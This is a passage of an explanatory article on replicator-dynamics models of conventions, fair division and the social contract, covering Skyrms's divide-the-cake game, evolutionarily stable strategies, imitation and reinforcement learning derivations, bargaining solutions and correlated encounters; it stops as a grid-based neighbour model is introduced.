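# Replicator-dynamics models of fairness, convention and the social contract

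## What is replicator dynamics, and how can it model a social contract?

Replicator dynamics is a mathematical rule for how the mix of behaviours in a population changes over time. Behaviours that do better than the population average become more common, and those that do worse become rarer. The rule comes from theoretical biology, where success is measured in offspring. Philosophers and economists have since used it to model customs, such as which side of the road people drive on, how two people split a windfall, and whether neighbours help with a harvest. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, treats a social contract as an assemblage of norms rather than a single agreement. A norm, in this sense, is a convention that people back with sanctions, whether legal penalties or social pressure.

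### Contracts that people choose and contracts that grow

Most social contract theorists ask what rational people would agree to if they were setting up a society from scratch. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), tried to show that self-interested people would accept common rules because they would do worse without them. In the twentieth century John Harsanyi and John Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Theories of this kind more or less assume that everyone who reasons properly arrives at the same contract, and this agreement is supposed to give the contract its authority.

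David Hume, writing in 1740, instead compared property, language and money to two men rowing a boat together without having promised each other anything. He thought these conventions had developed slowly, as people repeatedly found it inconvenient to break the emerging rule. In the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), hunters can catch a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* recounts Skyrms's later argument that people face the hunters' choice whenever they decide whether to adopt or change a social contract. Hume's account overlaps with Hobbes's. Hobbes also warned that no society would knowingly admit a man who breaks his covenants, and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, sets that remark beside Hume's observation that people do favours because they expect favours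 back.

Rational choice theory has trouble singling out an even split, as Skyrms shows with a simple problem in the first chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract*. Two people each write down a claim to a share of a cake. If the claims total more than 100%, neither gets anything; otherwise each gets what they claimed. Claiming half each is stable, because a person who asked for more would get nothing and a person who asked for less would get less. But the same is true of any pair of positive claims that add up to 100%, such as two-thirds and one-third. Harsanyi has people choose a division before a fair coin decides who gets which piece. This still gives no reason to prefer an even split to a 99–1 split if people care only about the expected amount of cake, because both average out at half. Rawls gets the even split by telling people to maximise the worst they could receive, but Skyrms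 asks why both should be so pessimistic when an uneven split cannot turn out badly for both.

Skyrms asks which social contract a population would reach from a given starting point, rather than which one reasonable people would choose. On the evolutionary view, several contracts are usually possible, and the population's history helps determine which one it reaches. An existing contract may therefore be a bad one, and people can try to change it.

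Five authors did much to turn Hume's picture into models. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used rational-choice game theory to analyse conventions as solutions to recurrent coordination problems, and signalling games to show how words could have meanings without an earlier agreement in words. The economist Robert Sugden, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), modelled how rules of property and mutual aid could emerge from repeated play among people without a state. Ken Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) used the theory of indefinitely repeated games to argue that what Binmore calls the game of life has the structure of a bargaining problem. In 1993, Peyton Young added people who occasionally experiment or make mistakes, which let researchers ask which convention a society will follow most of the time. Skyrms brought in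 replicator dynamics in the first edition of *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) to study how often a population would end up sharing equally.

### A population of drivers

In this literature, a game is any situation in which what one person gets also depends on what others do. A strategy is a way of playing the game, and a payoff is a number that measures how well things turned out for a player. For example, drivers meet head-on in pairs on a narrow lane. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0.

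A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Both keeping left and both keeping right are examples. Mohlin, Ostling and Wang point out that John Nash saw two ways to understand the idea. An equilibrium may result from deliberate calculation by each player, or it may be the state in which a process of evolution or learning comes to rest. The definition is a little too weak for the second interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players who both use strategy A get 2 each, and every other pairing gives them 1 each. If everybody uses B, nobody gains by switching to A alone, so all-B is a Nash equilibrium. But nobody loses by switching either, and once two A-players happen to meet, they earn 2 each and A begins to spread.

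The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price closed the gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no small group of players with another strategy can invade. Write u(S, T) for the payoff to S when it meets T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of these holds:

- u(S, S) > u(T, S), so that the invader does worse against the natives than they do against each other; or
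- u(S, S) = u(T, S) and u(S, T) > u(T, T), so that the invader ties with the natives at first, but they do better against it than it does against itself.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but the A-and-B example shows that the converse is false. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS. In the driving game, keeping left and keeping right are both ESSs.

None of this settles how a population arrives at one stable state or the other. For that the theory needs a rule of change, and the replicator equation is the simplest in common use. In its discrete form, with one step per generation, it reads:

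next share = current share × own payoff ÷ average payoff

or x′ = x · u / ū, where x is the share of the population using a strategy, u is the average payoff to its users, and ū is the average payoff across everybody.

Suppose 60% of the drivers start out keeping left and drivers meet at random. A left-keeper meets another left-keeper 60% of the time, so the average payoff is 0.6 for left-keepers and 0.4 for right-keepers. The population average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In the next generation, the share of left-keepers is 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52, or about 69%. That larger share raises the payoff for keeping left, so the share grows faster in the following generation.

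| Generation | Share keeping left | Payoff to left | Payoff to right | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 0.835 | 0.165 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.928 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

Four generations is suspiciously quick, and the speed is partly due to the choice of payoffs. Modellers often add a base payoff to what each individual gets from the game, because other things also affect how well a life goes. With a base payoff of 1, the share of left-keepers rises from 60% to only 63% in the first step, though everyone still ends up keeping left.

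The continuous form comes from looking at the change per step. Subtracting x from both sides of the discrete rule gives x′ − x = x(u − ū)/ū. If the steps are small, a differential equation approximates them, and since dividing by a positive average alters the population's speed but not its path, most authors drop the division:

dx/dt = x(u − ū)

According to the encyclopedia entry *Replicator Dynamics*, Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker first formulated the equation in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983.

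For the drivers, the continuous equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), where x is the share of the population that keeps left. This share grows when it is above one half and shrinks when it is below. At exactly one half, the two strategies earn the same and the mix stays constant, but any small disturbance moves the population toward all-left or all-right. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting mixes from which a population ends there, so the basin of all-left is every mix with a left-keeping majority, and the basin of all-right is every mix with a right-keeping majority. Either outcome is a convention, meaning a stable way of solving a recurrent coordination problem that people could have solved differently. The drivers end up with a rule that suits all of them, though nobody proposed it, and only the starting mix determines which side they keep to.

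Some populations never become uniform. In the Hawk-Dove game, two individuals contest a resource. Hawks fight to the end, while Doves give way to Hawks and share with other Doves. With Skyrms's numbers, two Hawks get 0 each, two Doves get 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 1. Hawks do better than Doves only while they make up less than two-thirds of the population, so the population settles at that share, where both strategies earn 4/3. A stable state in which two or more strategies persist is called a polymorphism. A population of Doves would earn more, at 2 each, but Hawks could invade it. Maynard Smith and Price suggested another rule, which is to fight if you were there first and retreat if you are the newcomer. If everyone follows it and is the first-comer half the time, the average payoff rises to 2.5. The rule amounts to a crude form of property.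 It is also a convention, because the opposite rule, under which the newcomer wins, would pay just as well.

### Reproduction, imitation and reinforcement

An equation for breeding populations applies to customs only if something people do changes the shares of strategies at the same rate. In the biological case, a payoff is an expected number of offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. Multiplying the number of individuals using each strategy by its payoff and dividing by the new total gives the discrete equation. This derivation assumes that strategies breed true, that encounters are random and that the population is large enough for averages to be reliable, but it doesn't require individuals to think. Skyrms starts from this version, in which the cake is a quantity of Darwinian fitness. Taken literally, it has little to do with most human customs. Driving on the customary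 side of the road, for example, affects how many children people have only by helping them survive. Skyrms says explicitly that the approach implies no genetic determinism.

The interpretation of replicator dynamics that matters most for the social contract is imitation. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, gives imitation as the rationale for applying replicator dynamics to culture. Economists including Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, and Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, worked out the connection between imitation and replicator dynamics. Under Schlag's rule, each person looks at one other person, chosen at random, after each round. If the other person did no better, the observer carries on as before. If the other person did better, the observer copies them with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

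The driving example shows how imitation produces the equation. Suppose each driver compares the payoff from their last encounter with that of one other driver and, if the other did better, copies them with a probability equal to the gap. With 60% keeping left, a right-keeper observes a left-keeper in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of all observations. The right-keeper switches if their own last meeting went wrong (probability 0.6) and the left-keeper's went well (also 0.6), so 0.24 × 0.36 = 8.64% of the population moves from right to left. Another 0.24 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.84% moves from left to right. The net gain for keeping left is 4.8 percentage points, and the continuous equation gives the same rate, 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048. In general, the net flow from strategy j to strategy i is proportional to xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), and summing over all j gives xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

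The probability of copying should rise in proportion to the payoff gap because people see single results, which are partly luck, and proportional copying makes the luck cancel on average. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves the result for this case, where players compare their current payoffs instead of long-run averages. Schlag shows that, unlike proportional copying, the cruder rule of copying anyone who did better, by whatever margin, can lower expected payoffs. Under the cruder rule, a practice that usually yields slightly more but occasionally ruins people would win most comparisons and spread.

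Schlag also derives the rule from what a person with limited information would want, which makes its assumptions unusually clear. The person remembers only the current round, sees the action and payoff of one other individual, and wants a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the odds attached to the different actions. They ignore how their own choices affect what others do later, and payoffs must lie within known bounds. Under those conditions, proportional imitation does best among the rules that qualify, and in a large population the replicator dynamic approximates the result in the short run. For customs, I suspect the hardest assumption to meet is that people can observe each other's payoffs. A driver's dented bumper is easy to see, but it is much harder to see how much a neighbour has gained over the years from being generous, and harder still to compare that with one's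 own gains.

Reinforcement learning yields the same equation without any copying. A single learner replaces the population, and its probabilities of picking each action replace the shares. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) established the link, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) summarises the proof for a very simple procedure called Cross learning. The learner picks an action, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and raises the probability p of that action by r(1 − p). The probability q of each other action falls by rq.

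Suppose two drivers each keep left with probability 0.6. Both keep left 36% of the time, and each driver's probability of keeping left then rises by 0.4. Both keep right 16% of the time, and that probability then falls by 0.6. When they choose different sides, they get no reward and their probabilities stay the same. The expected change is 0.36 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.048, the same as under imitation.

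A learner's actual change can differ from the expected change, and steps that large would make its behaviour erratic, so the proof shrinks the steps towards zero. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated two Cross learners with steps a thousandth of the full size, the learners followed the predicted paths closely. Reinforcement requires less information than imitation, because learners need to know only their own rewards, but it is much slower. It also follows the replicator dynamics only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, Börgers and Sarin find that the replicator process still shapes the outcome, but so does probability matching, the tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they are rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

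### What the basic equation leaves out

A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero because the replicator equation multiplies by the current share. Imitators cannot copy what nobody does. If every driver keeps left, no one will ever discover keeping right. That is harmless, but a missing strategy stays missing even when it would do better than the ones in use. New strategies can appear under other rules, such as the Brown–Nash–von Neumann dynamics, in which people compare every possible strategy, used or unused, with the population average. This requires more knowledge of the game, but it does not always lead to more rational results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that a strategy that is worse than some other in every circumstance can survive in these better-informed populations. Replicator dynamics always eliminates such strategies in the long run, provided that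 every strategy is present at the start.

The equation also leaves out chance, because it describes the limit of a very large population, where luck averages out. In the Wright–Fisher process, a finite counterpart described in *further learning dynamics*, each member of the next generation draws a strategy at random, with odds that depend on how well the strategies have done. Suppose there are only ten drivers, and each newcomer keeps left with the 69.2% probability from the table. About one time in twenty, most of the next generation will keep right, which puts the population in the other basin. With a thousand drivers, the chance of this is negligible. Small communities may therefore reach conventions that the equation would rule out from their starting point, and given enough time, rare experiments can dislodge even a settled convention.

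The equation also leaves out foresight. Schlag's imitators respond to the last round without considering how the population is changing, so too many of them can adopt a strategy that has an advantage only when few people use it. The equation doesn't allow for people who learn in different ways either, yet *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* reports games in which even an arbitrarily small chance of using a second learning rule can shift a population to a different equilibrium.

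Finally, the basic equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real people deal mostly with family, neighbours and colleagues, and they avoid those who have cheated them. This difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With random meetings, defectors take over. In Skyrms's version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. If each type met only its own kind, cooperators would earn 3 and defectors 2, so cooperation would spread through the population under the same equation and payoffs.

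## Why do populations dividing a cake often settle on equal shares?

Skyrms's cake problem is an example of the Nash demand game, which John Nash devised as a simple model of bargaining. Philosophers also call the game divide-the-cake or divide-the-dollar. If the two players' demands add up to more than the whole cake, each player receives the disagreement payoff, which in the cake problem is nothing. Skyrms mentions an experiment in which Nydegger and Owen asked pairs of people to divide a dollar, and every pair agreed to split it evenly. The result surprised nobody, but rational choice theory does not predict it.

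Every division of the whole cake is a Nash equilibrium, and assuming only that both players are rational and know this of each other rules out even fewer outcomes. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) imagine that Jack demands 90% because he expects Jill to demand 10%, and he expects this because he thinks she expects him to demand 90%. Jill demands 75% because of similar guesses about Jack. Neither has made a logical error, but their demands add up to more than the whole cake, so both get nothing.

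In an evolving population, a demand also has to do well against copies of itself. If everyone demands 60%, nobody gets anything, and a newcomer who asks for 30% gets it every time. If everyone demands 30%, a newcomer can ask for 40% and get it. If everyone demands the whole cake, a lone newcomer also gets nothing, but a few newcomers who each ask for 45% will sometimes meet one another and get it. Half is the only shared demand that newcomers can't undermine in any of these ways. Skyrms calls the reason a "Darwinian veil of ignorance", because a strategy's payoff depends on the strategies it meets and never on who is using it. This argument covers only populations in which everyone makes the same demand, but a population can also settle into a mixture of demands.

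### Three demands

The smallest version that allows such mixtures has three strategies. Modest players demand 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. Each row shows what a player gets against each kind of partner.

| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Write m, f and g for the shares of modest, fair and greedy players in a large population whose members meet at random. The average payoffs are then:

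- modest: 1/3
- fair: 1/2 × (1 − g)
- greedy: 2/3 × m

If everyone is fair, everyone gets 1/2. A modest newcomer gets 1/3 and a greedy newcomer gets nothing, so neither can spread.

In the other stable state, a polymorphism, half the population is modest and half is greedy. Greedy players then earn 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as modest players. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their payoff drops below 1/3. If they become rarer, their payoff rises above 1/3, so either way the population moves back to an even mixture.

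A fair newcomer to this population earns on average only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while everyone else earns 1/3. Like a greedy player, the newcomer gets a share only when it meets someone from the modest half of the population, but its share is smaller. Fair players would do better if they met one another, but they almost never do when they are rare.

Everyone in this arrangement, even the greedy, earns less than the 1/2 they would get if all players were fair. On average, a third of the cake is wasted, because in a quarter of meetings two modest players leave a third of it unclaimed, and in another quarter two greedy players lose all of it.

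In one other state, all three strategies are present and none is gaining on the others. Fair players earn as much as modest ones when 1/2 × (1 − g) = 1/3, so g = 1/3. Greedy players do so when 2/3 × m = 1/3, so m = 1/2. This leaves f = 1/6. The balance is unstable. If a few greedy players become fair, so that fair players make up 18% of the population and greedy players 32%, the fair payoff rises to 0.34 and fairness spreads. If the same number of fair players become greedy instead, the fair payoff falls below 1/3 and fairness declines. Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that this point is a saddle, meaning that the population moves towards it from some directions and away from it in others.

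Two populations that start with different mixes of modest, fair and greedy players show how this works. Both follow the discrete replicator rule, and the figures give each type's percentage of the population.

| Generation | Starting from equal thirds | Starting with 60% greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 30 / 10 / 60 |
| 1 | 38 / 38 / 25 | 42 / 8 / 50 |
| 2 | 38 / 43 / 19 | 47 / 7 / 47 |
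| 5 | 28 / 67 / 5 | 50 / 4 / 46 |
| 10 | 6 / 94 / 0 | 50 / 1 / 48 |

In the first population, the greedy decline immediately because two-thirds of the people they meet will not settle for less than half. As the greedy disappear, fair players get their half almost every time and overtake the modest. In the second population, the greedy also decline at first, but mainly modest players replace them, and the greedy soon meet enough modest players to survive.

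A population with more than 70% fair players is certain to end up with equal shares, because fair players earn more than 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35, while modest players earn 1/3 and greedy ones at most 0.2. The first population in the table started with far fewer fair players and still reached equal division, so the basin of attraction of equal division extends well below the 70% threshold.

### Ten dimes and 100,000 populations

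Alexander and Skyrms measured the basins in a richer game, where two people divide ten dimes and each can demand any whole number of them. They picked a starting mix of demands at random, ran the discrete replicator dynamics until the population settled, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table's first two columns come from their simulations, and the last two follow from the payoffs.

| Final state | Populations | Mix of demands | Money wasted |
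|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 100% demand 5 | 0% |
| 4–6 polymorphism | 27,469 | 67% demand 4, 33% demand 6 | 20% |
| 3–7 polymorphism | 8,801 | 43% demand 3, 57% demand 7 | 40% |
| 2–8 polymorphism | 1,483 | 25% demand 2, 75% demand 8 | 60% |
| 1–9 polymorphism | 38 | 11% demand 1, 89% demand 9 | 80% |

Populations reached equal division more often than all the polymorphisms combined. This held when Alexander and Skyrms divided the money more coarsely or more finely, with between 57% and 63% of starting points leading to equal shares. The next most common outcome was always the polymorphism closest to an even split. When people divide a hundred pennies, the demands in that polymorphism are 49 and 51, so a population that doesn't reach equal division may still come very close to it.

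The results do not depend on the exact replicator equation. Alexander and Skyrms also simulated populations of 10,000 in which each person compared themselves with eight randomly chosen others every generation. Equal shares prevailed in 68% of populations when people copied the most successful of the eight, and in 70% when they copied any of the more successful strategies with a probability that depended on its success. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, returned to the model with three demands and paired off the members of a finite population until everyone had played. Their averaged results closely matched Skyrms's results for an infinite population.

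Players in these models don't care how much anyone else gets. Equal division has an advantage because it is efficient. Half is the largest demand that two players can both make without losing everything, and two fair players who meet use up the whole cake. The more fair players there are, the better each of them does, up to half the cake. In a polymorphism, the average payoff never exceeds the lower of the two demands. Members of a 3–7 population earn an average of three dimes each because their demands often add up to more or less than the whole cake. The table shows that the more wasteful a state is, the fewer populations end up in it.

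Equal shares are efficient, but that does not guarantee that a population will reach them. Everyone in a 3–7 population would gain if all of them switched to demanding five, but a few people who switch on their own earn an average of 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1 dimes, instead of 3. An unequal division can also be efficient. If one person reliably took seven dimes and the other three, nothing would be wasted. The players here cannot arrange this because, unlike players in a population divided into visible groups, they have no way of telling who should take the larger share.

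### What "likely" means

The 62% figure depends on both the game and how starting points are chosen. Alexander and Skyrms treat every possible mix of demands as equally probable. In the three-demand game, the mixes form a triangle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* explain that the larger the area from which populations reach an outcome, the more likely that outcome is. D'Arms and colleagues point out that this follows only if all starting points are equally probable. No historical evidence suggests that human societies started from a mix drawn at random from the triangle.

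The assumption that starting mixes are drawn evenly also explains some of the tendency towards equal shares. It means that each of the eleven possible demands in the ten-dime game, from zero to ten, starts with an average share of one-eleventh. In a population with exactly those shares, someone who demands d dimes succeeds against the 11 − d demands compatible with theirs, so their average payoff is d(11 − d)/11. This is highest for demands of five and six, which tie at about 2.7 dimes. Middling demands therefore tend to have an advantage before any norm exists. A population with a more lopsided starting mix can settle on unequal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plots one in which 80% of people initially ask for four slices out of ten. Because so many people ask for only four, it is profitable to ask for six, and the population settles into the 4–6 polymorphism.

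Even if the odds are right, how much they explain is debatable. On Carl Hempel's account of statistical explanation, showing that an outcome had a probability above one half can be enough to explain it, other things being equal. D'Arms and colleagues would prefer a result under which practically every starting point led to equal shares, and random encounters do not produce one. Skyrms largely agrees. He argues that a state's stability against small disturbances explains only how a population could have ended up there. Explaining why it had to would require the state to attract populations from every starting point. He concedes that the three-demand model with random encounters is not a very impressive explanation of egalitarian norms. His stronger claims concern populations whose members tend to meet their own kind. A polymorphism can also break down after enough rare experiments, though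 this may take a very long time.

### Adding other strategies

Three fixed demands are a short menu. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, add a strategy called Mix, under which a player demands 1/3 half the time and 2/3 the other half. The payoffs among the first three strategies stay the same, and Mix adds these:

| Partner | What the partner gets against Mix | What Mix gets against the partner |
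|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fair | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Greedy | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Another Mix player | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Mix is an ESS. Fair players who enter a population of Mix players earn 1/4, while the natives earn 1/3 against each other. Modest and greedy newcomers also earn 1/3 against the natives, so the ESS definition requires Mix to earn more against each type than that type earns against itself. Mix earns 1/2 against modest players, who earn 1/3 against each other, and 1/6 against greedy players, who earn nothing against each other. Demanding half is therefore the only ESS among fixed demands, but not the only one when mixed strategies are allowed.

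A population of Mix players produces the same demands as the modest–greedy polymorphism, half for 1/3 and half for 2/3. In a finite population, however, Mix is more robust than the polymorphism, because chance can upset the balance between modest and greedy players, while each Mix player is equally likely to make either demand. Barrett and colleagues could not say whether Mix was also more robust than fairness, and they argued that nobody should call equal division robust until someone had examined strategies of this kind.

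In a population made up only of fair players and Mix players, where a share f is fair, fair players earn 1/4 + f/4 on average and Mix players earn 1/3 − f/6. These are equal when f is 1/5, so fairness takes over from any starting share above 20%. A similar result holds for every mixed strategy that alternates between a low demand x and a high demand 1 − x in the proportions that make both earn the same on average. Fair players gain against such a strategy once their share exceeds x/(1 + 2x), which is always less than a quarter, so the strategy can keep out only a small minority of fair players. These results do not cover populations in which many mixed strategies compete at once.

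How demands are inherited can also matter. Imitators can copy a demand whole, as the replicator equation requires, but sexual reproduction shuffles genes. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* models the same three demands with a genetic basis and reaches very different results. Skyrms's result is therefore better supported as an account of culture than of biology.

People can also adjust their demands to the person they are bargaining with. In a model from Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, two players divide ten units fifty times, demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 each time. Each player tallies the other's past demands and picks the best response to them. When both players care only about their own share and start with random expectations, they end up splitting evenly in about 82% of runs. A selfish player who thinks the other is equally likely to make any of the three demands will ask for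 5, because that yields 3.3 units on average, compared with 2.5 for either alternative.

Torsell then lets the selfish compete with people who dislike inequality, and who value an outcome less the bigger the gap between the two shares. Evolution rewards only what players actually receive, so this dislike might seem to be a handicap. These are the average totals over fifty rounds when the dislike is mild:

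| | Against selfish | Against inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequality-averse | 236 | 234 |

Inequality-averse players do better than selfish players against both types, so they take over under the replicator dynamics or any other rule that makes types with higher payoffs grow faster. When two of them meet, they reach a stable division after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players, and lose less while they are still learning. Against a selfish partner, they are less willing to settle for the low share, so the few runs that end unequally usually favour them (7% of all runs, against 2% that favour the selfish player). Their advantage shrinks when the unequal demands are only four and six, because the rounded payoffs no longer put them strictly ahead in every pairing. The model also draws players' initial expectations at random, which raises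 the same question as drawing a population's starting mix at random. Still, it shows one way a taste for equality could spread in a population that starts out selfish.

### When the bargainers are not alike

Everything so far has assumed that both players want the cake equally and lose equally if they fail to agree. That changes if Ann and Ben are dividing ten dimes and Ann has another offer worth two dimes if the talks break down. For such cases, Nash proposed choosing the feasible division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If Ann gets *a* dimes, the product is (*a* − 2)(10 − *a*), which is largest when *a* = 6. The Nash bargaining solution therefore gives Ann six dimes and Ben four. It is a different idea from a Nash equilibrium, since any full division that gives Ann more than two dimes and Ben more than none is also an equilibrium of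 the demand game.

There are several rival rules. The egalitarian solution gives both people equal gains. The utilitarian solution maximizes the total gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The rules often agree when people are alike but can diverge widely when people differ. Each entry shows Ann's dimes first.

| Situation | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
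|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben are alike | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–5 | any full division |
| Ann has another offer worth 2 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | any full division that gives Ann at least 2 |
| Ann gains twice as much from each dime | 5–5 | 3.3–6.7 | 5–5 | 10–0 |
| Ann has no use for more than 6 dimes | 5–5 | 5–5 | 3.75–6.25 | any full division that gives Ann at most 6 |

Philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Peter Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution in *Strategic Justice*. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports his criticism of the usual arguments for the Nash solution but also points to possible weaknesses in his own case.

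Evolutionary models can treat these rules as strategies. People face many different bargaining problems, are equally likely to be in Ann's position or Ben's, and apply their own rule each time. If two people's rules give different divisions, both get their disagreement payoffs. This is a poor test of the rules, because any rule can persist once everyone uses it. Newcomers with a different rule do no better, since they either propose the same divisions as everyone else or fail to reach agreements.

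The models become more informative if people can keep talking. Suppose that two people whose rules conflict first discard every division that gives either of them more than both rules would allow, and then apply their rules again to what is left. Discarding these options does not change what the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules recommend. It can change what the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule recommends, because that rule depends on the most each person could get. For example, suppose Ann gains twice as much as Ben from each dime. If Ann is utilitarian and demands all ten dimes, while Ben follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and proposes five each, Ben's proposal for himself falls to 3.3 dimes, then to 2.5, and eventually to nothing.

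This favours the utilitarian rule. In the same case, utilitarians average ten units of benefit across the two positions, Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainers 7.5 and egalitarians 6.7. Utilitarians can invade a Kalai–Smorodinsky population because its members give in to them. They cannot invade an egalitarian population directly, since neither side gives in, but Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainers can, because they give in to the egalitarians and do better among themselves. Utilitarians can then invade the Kalai–Smorodinsky population. Of the four rules, only the utilitarian one is safe, in every set of bargaining problems, from newcomers who would do better than the natives.

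A similar weakness affects the people David Gauthier describes in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). They follow a rule equivalent to Kalai–Smorodinsky with anyone who shares it, and otherwise do whatever gives them the highest payoff. This protects them from ordinary egoists, but when someone insists on the utilitarian division, they gain nothing extra unless they give in. They give in, and the utilitarian's average payoff is higher than their own.

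These results depend heavily on the procedure for resolving disagreements, which rewards stubbornness. They also require a common scale for measuring what Ann and Ben gain. Above all, they assume that everyone takes both positions equally often, so that a person who gets nothing today can expect to get everything another time. Harsanyi's coin toss similarly gives each person an equal chance of either position in the original cake problem. If some people are always in Ben's position, the high average doesn't help them, because the utilitarian rule always gives them nothing.

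## Does the equal split survive when encounters are not random?

So far, every player has been equally likely to meet every other. When fair players are rare, they then almost never meet one another, so they cannot spread among modest and greedy players. Encounters are correlated when players meet others with the same strategy more often or less often than they would by chance. If they meet them less often, the encounters are anti-correlated.

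### How much correlation fairness needs

Skyrms represents the tendency of like to meet like with a single number, e, which is the same for every strategy:

p(S meets S) = p(S) + e(1 − p(S))

Let p(S) be the share of the population using strategy S, and let e measure how strongly players tend to meet others who use the same strategy. When e is 0, encounters are random, and when e is 1, players meet only others who use their strategy. The chance that an S-player meets someone using a different strategy T falls from p(T) in random encounters to (1 − e)p(T). If 10% of the population is fair and e is 0.2, a fair player's chance of meeting another fair player is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 28%.

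With m, f and g again standing for the shares of modest, fair and greedy players, the average payoffs become:

- modest: 1/3
- fair: 1/2 × (1 − (1 − e)g)
- greedy: 2/3 × (1 − e)m

Correlation lowers the payoff of greedy players, who get nothing from each other, but doesn't affect modest players, who get a third from anyone. In a population without fair players, the two types earn the same when (1 − e)m = 1/2, so the modest share m has to rise as e does. At e = 0.2, the mix is 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy instead of half and half.

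Suppose a few fair players enter this population. Each meets another fair player with probability e and a modest one with probability (1 − e)m, which is 1/2. It gets half the cake in both cases, so it earns 1/2 × (e + 1/2) = 1/4 + e/2 on average. When e is above 1/6, this exceeds the 1/3 that everyone else earns.

Smaller amounts of correlation also help the equal split. At the unstable equilibrium of all three strategies, 1/6 of players are fair when encounters are random, but only about 7% are fair when e = 0.1, so a smaller fair minority can take over. At e = 1/6, this equilibrium merges with the modest–greedy polymorphism, which then stops being stable.

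The population in the previous section started with 60% greedy players and lost its fair ones. With e = 0.2, the same population reaches equal shares. The figures give the percentages of modest, fair and greedy players.

| Generation | Random encounters | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 / 10 / 60 | 30 / 10 / 60 |
| 1 | 42 / 8 / 50 | 45 / 12 / 43 |
| 2 | 47 / 7 / 47 | 51 / 13 / 36 |
| 5 | 50 / 4 / 46 | 56 / 20 / 24 |
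| 10 | 50 / 1 / 48 | 41 / 52 / 7 |
| 20 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 2 / 98 / 0 |

As expected, the polymorphism virtually disappeared when D'Arms and colleagues ran simulations with e set to 0.2, slightly above the threshold of 1/6. Skyrms shows that at this level fair players earn more than the population average whenever they are mixed with other players. Equal shares therefore prevail under any dynamics in which strategies with above-average payoffs grow and those with below-average payoffs shrink, not only under the replicator equation.

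However, the advantage can be narrow. At e = 0.2, fair newcomers to the polymorphism earn 0.35, compared with 0.33 for everyone else. Schamehorn (2006) ran the model with finite populations in *The Viability of Skyrms' Divide the Cake Model*, and a few populations still ended up as a mix of modest and greedy players. A handful of fair players can die out if most of them happen to meet greedy ones.

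### Bargaining with the same neighbours

Skyrms's formula assumes correlation without explaining where it comes from. Alexander and Skyrms built a model in which correlation develops by itself. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, and each player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours. Each player then copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour's total winnings were higher than its own.

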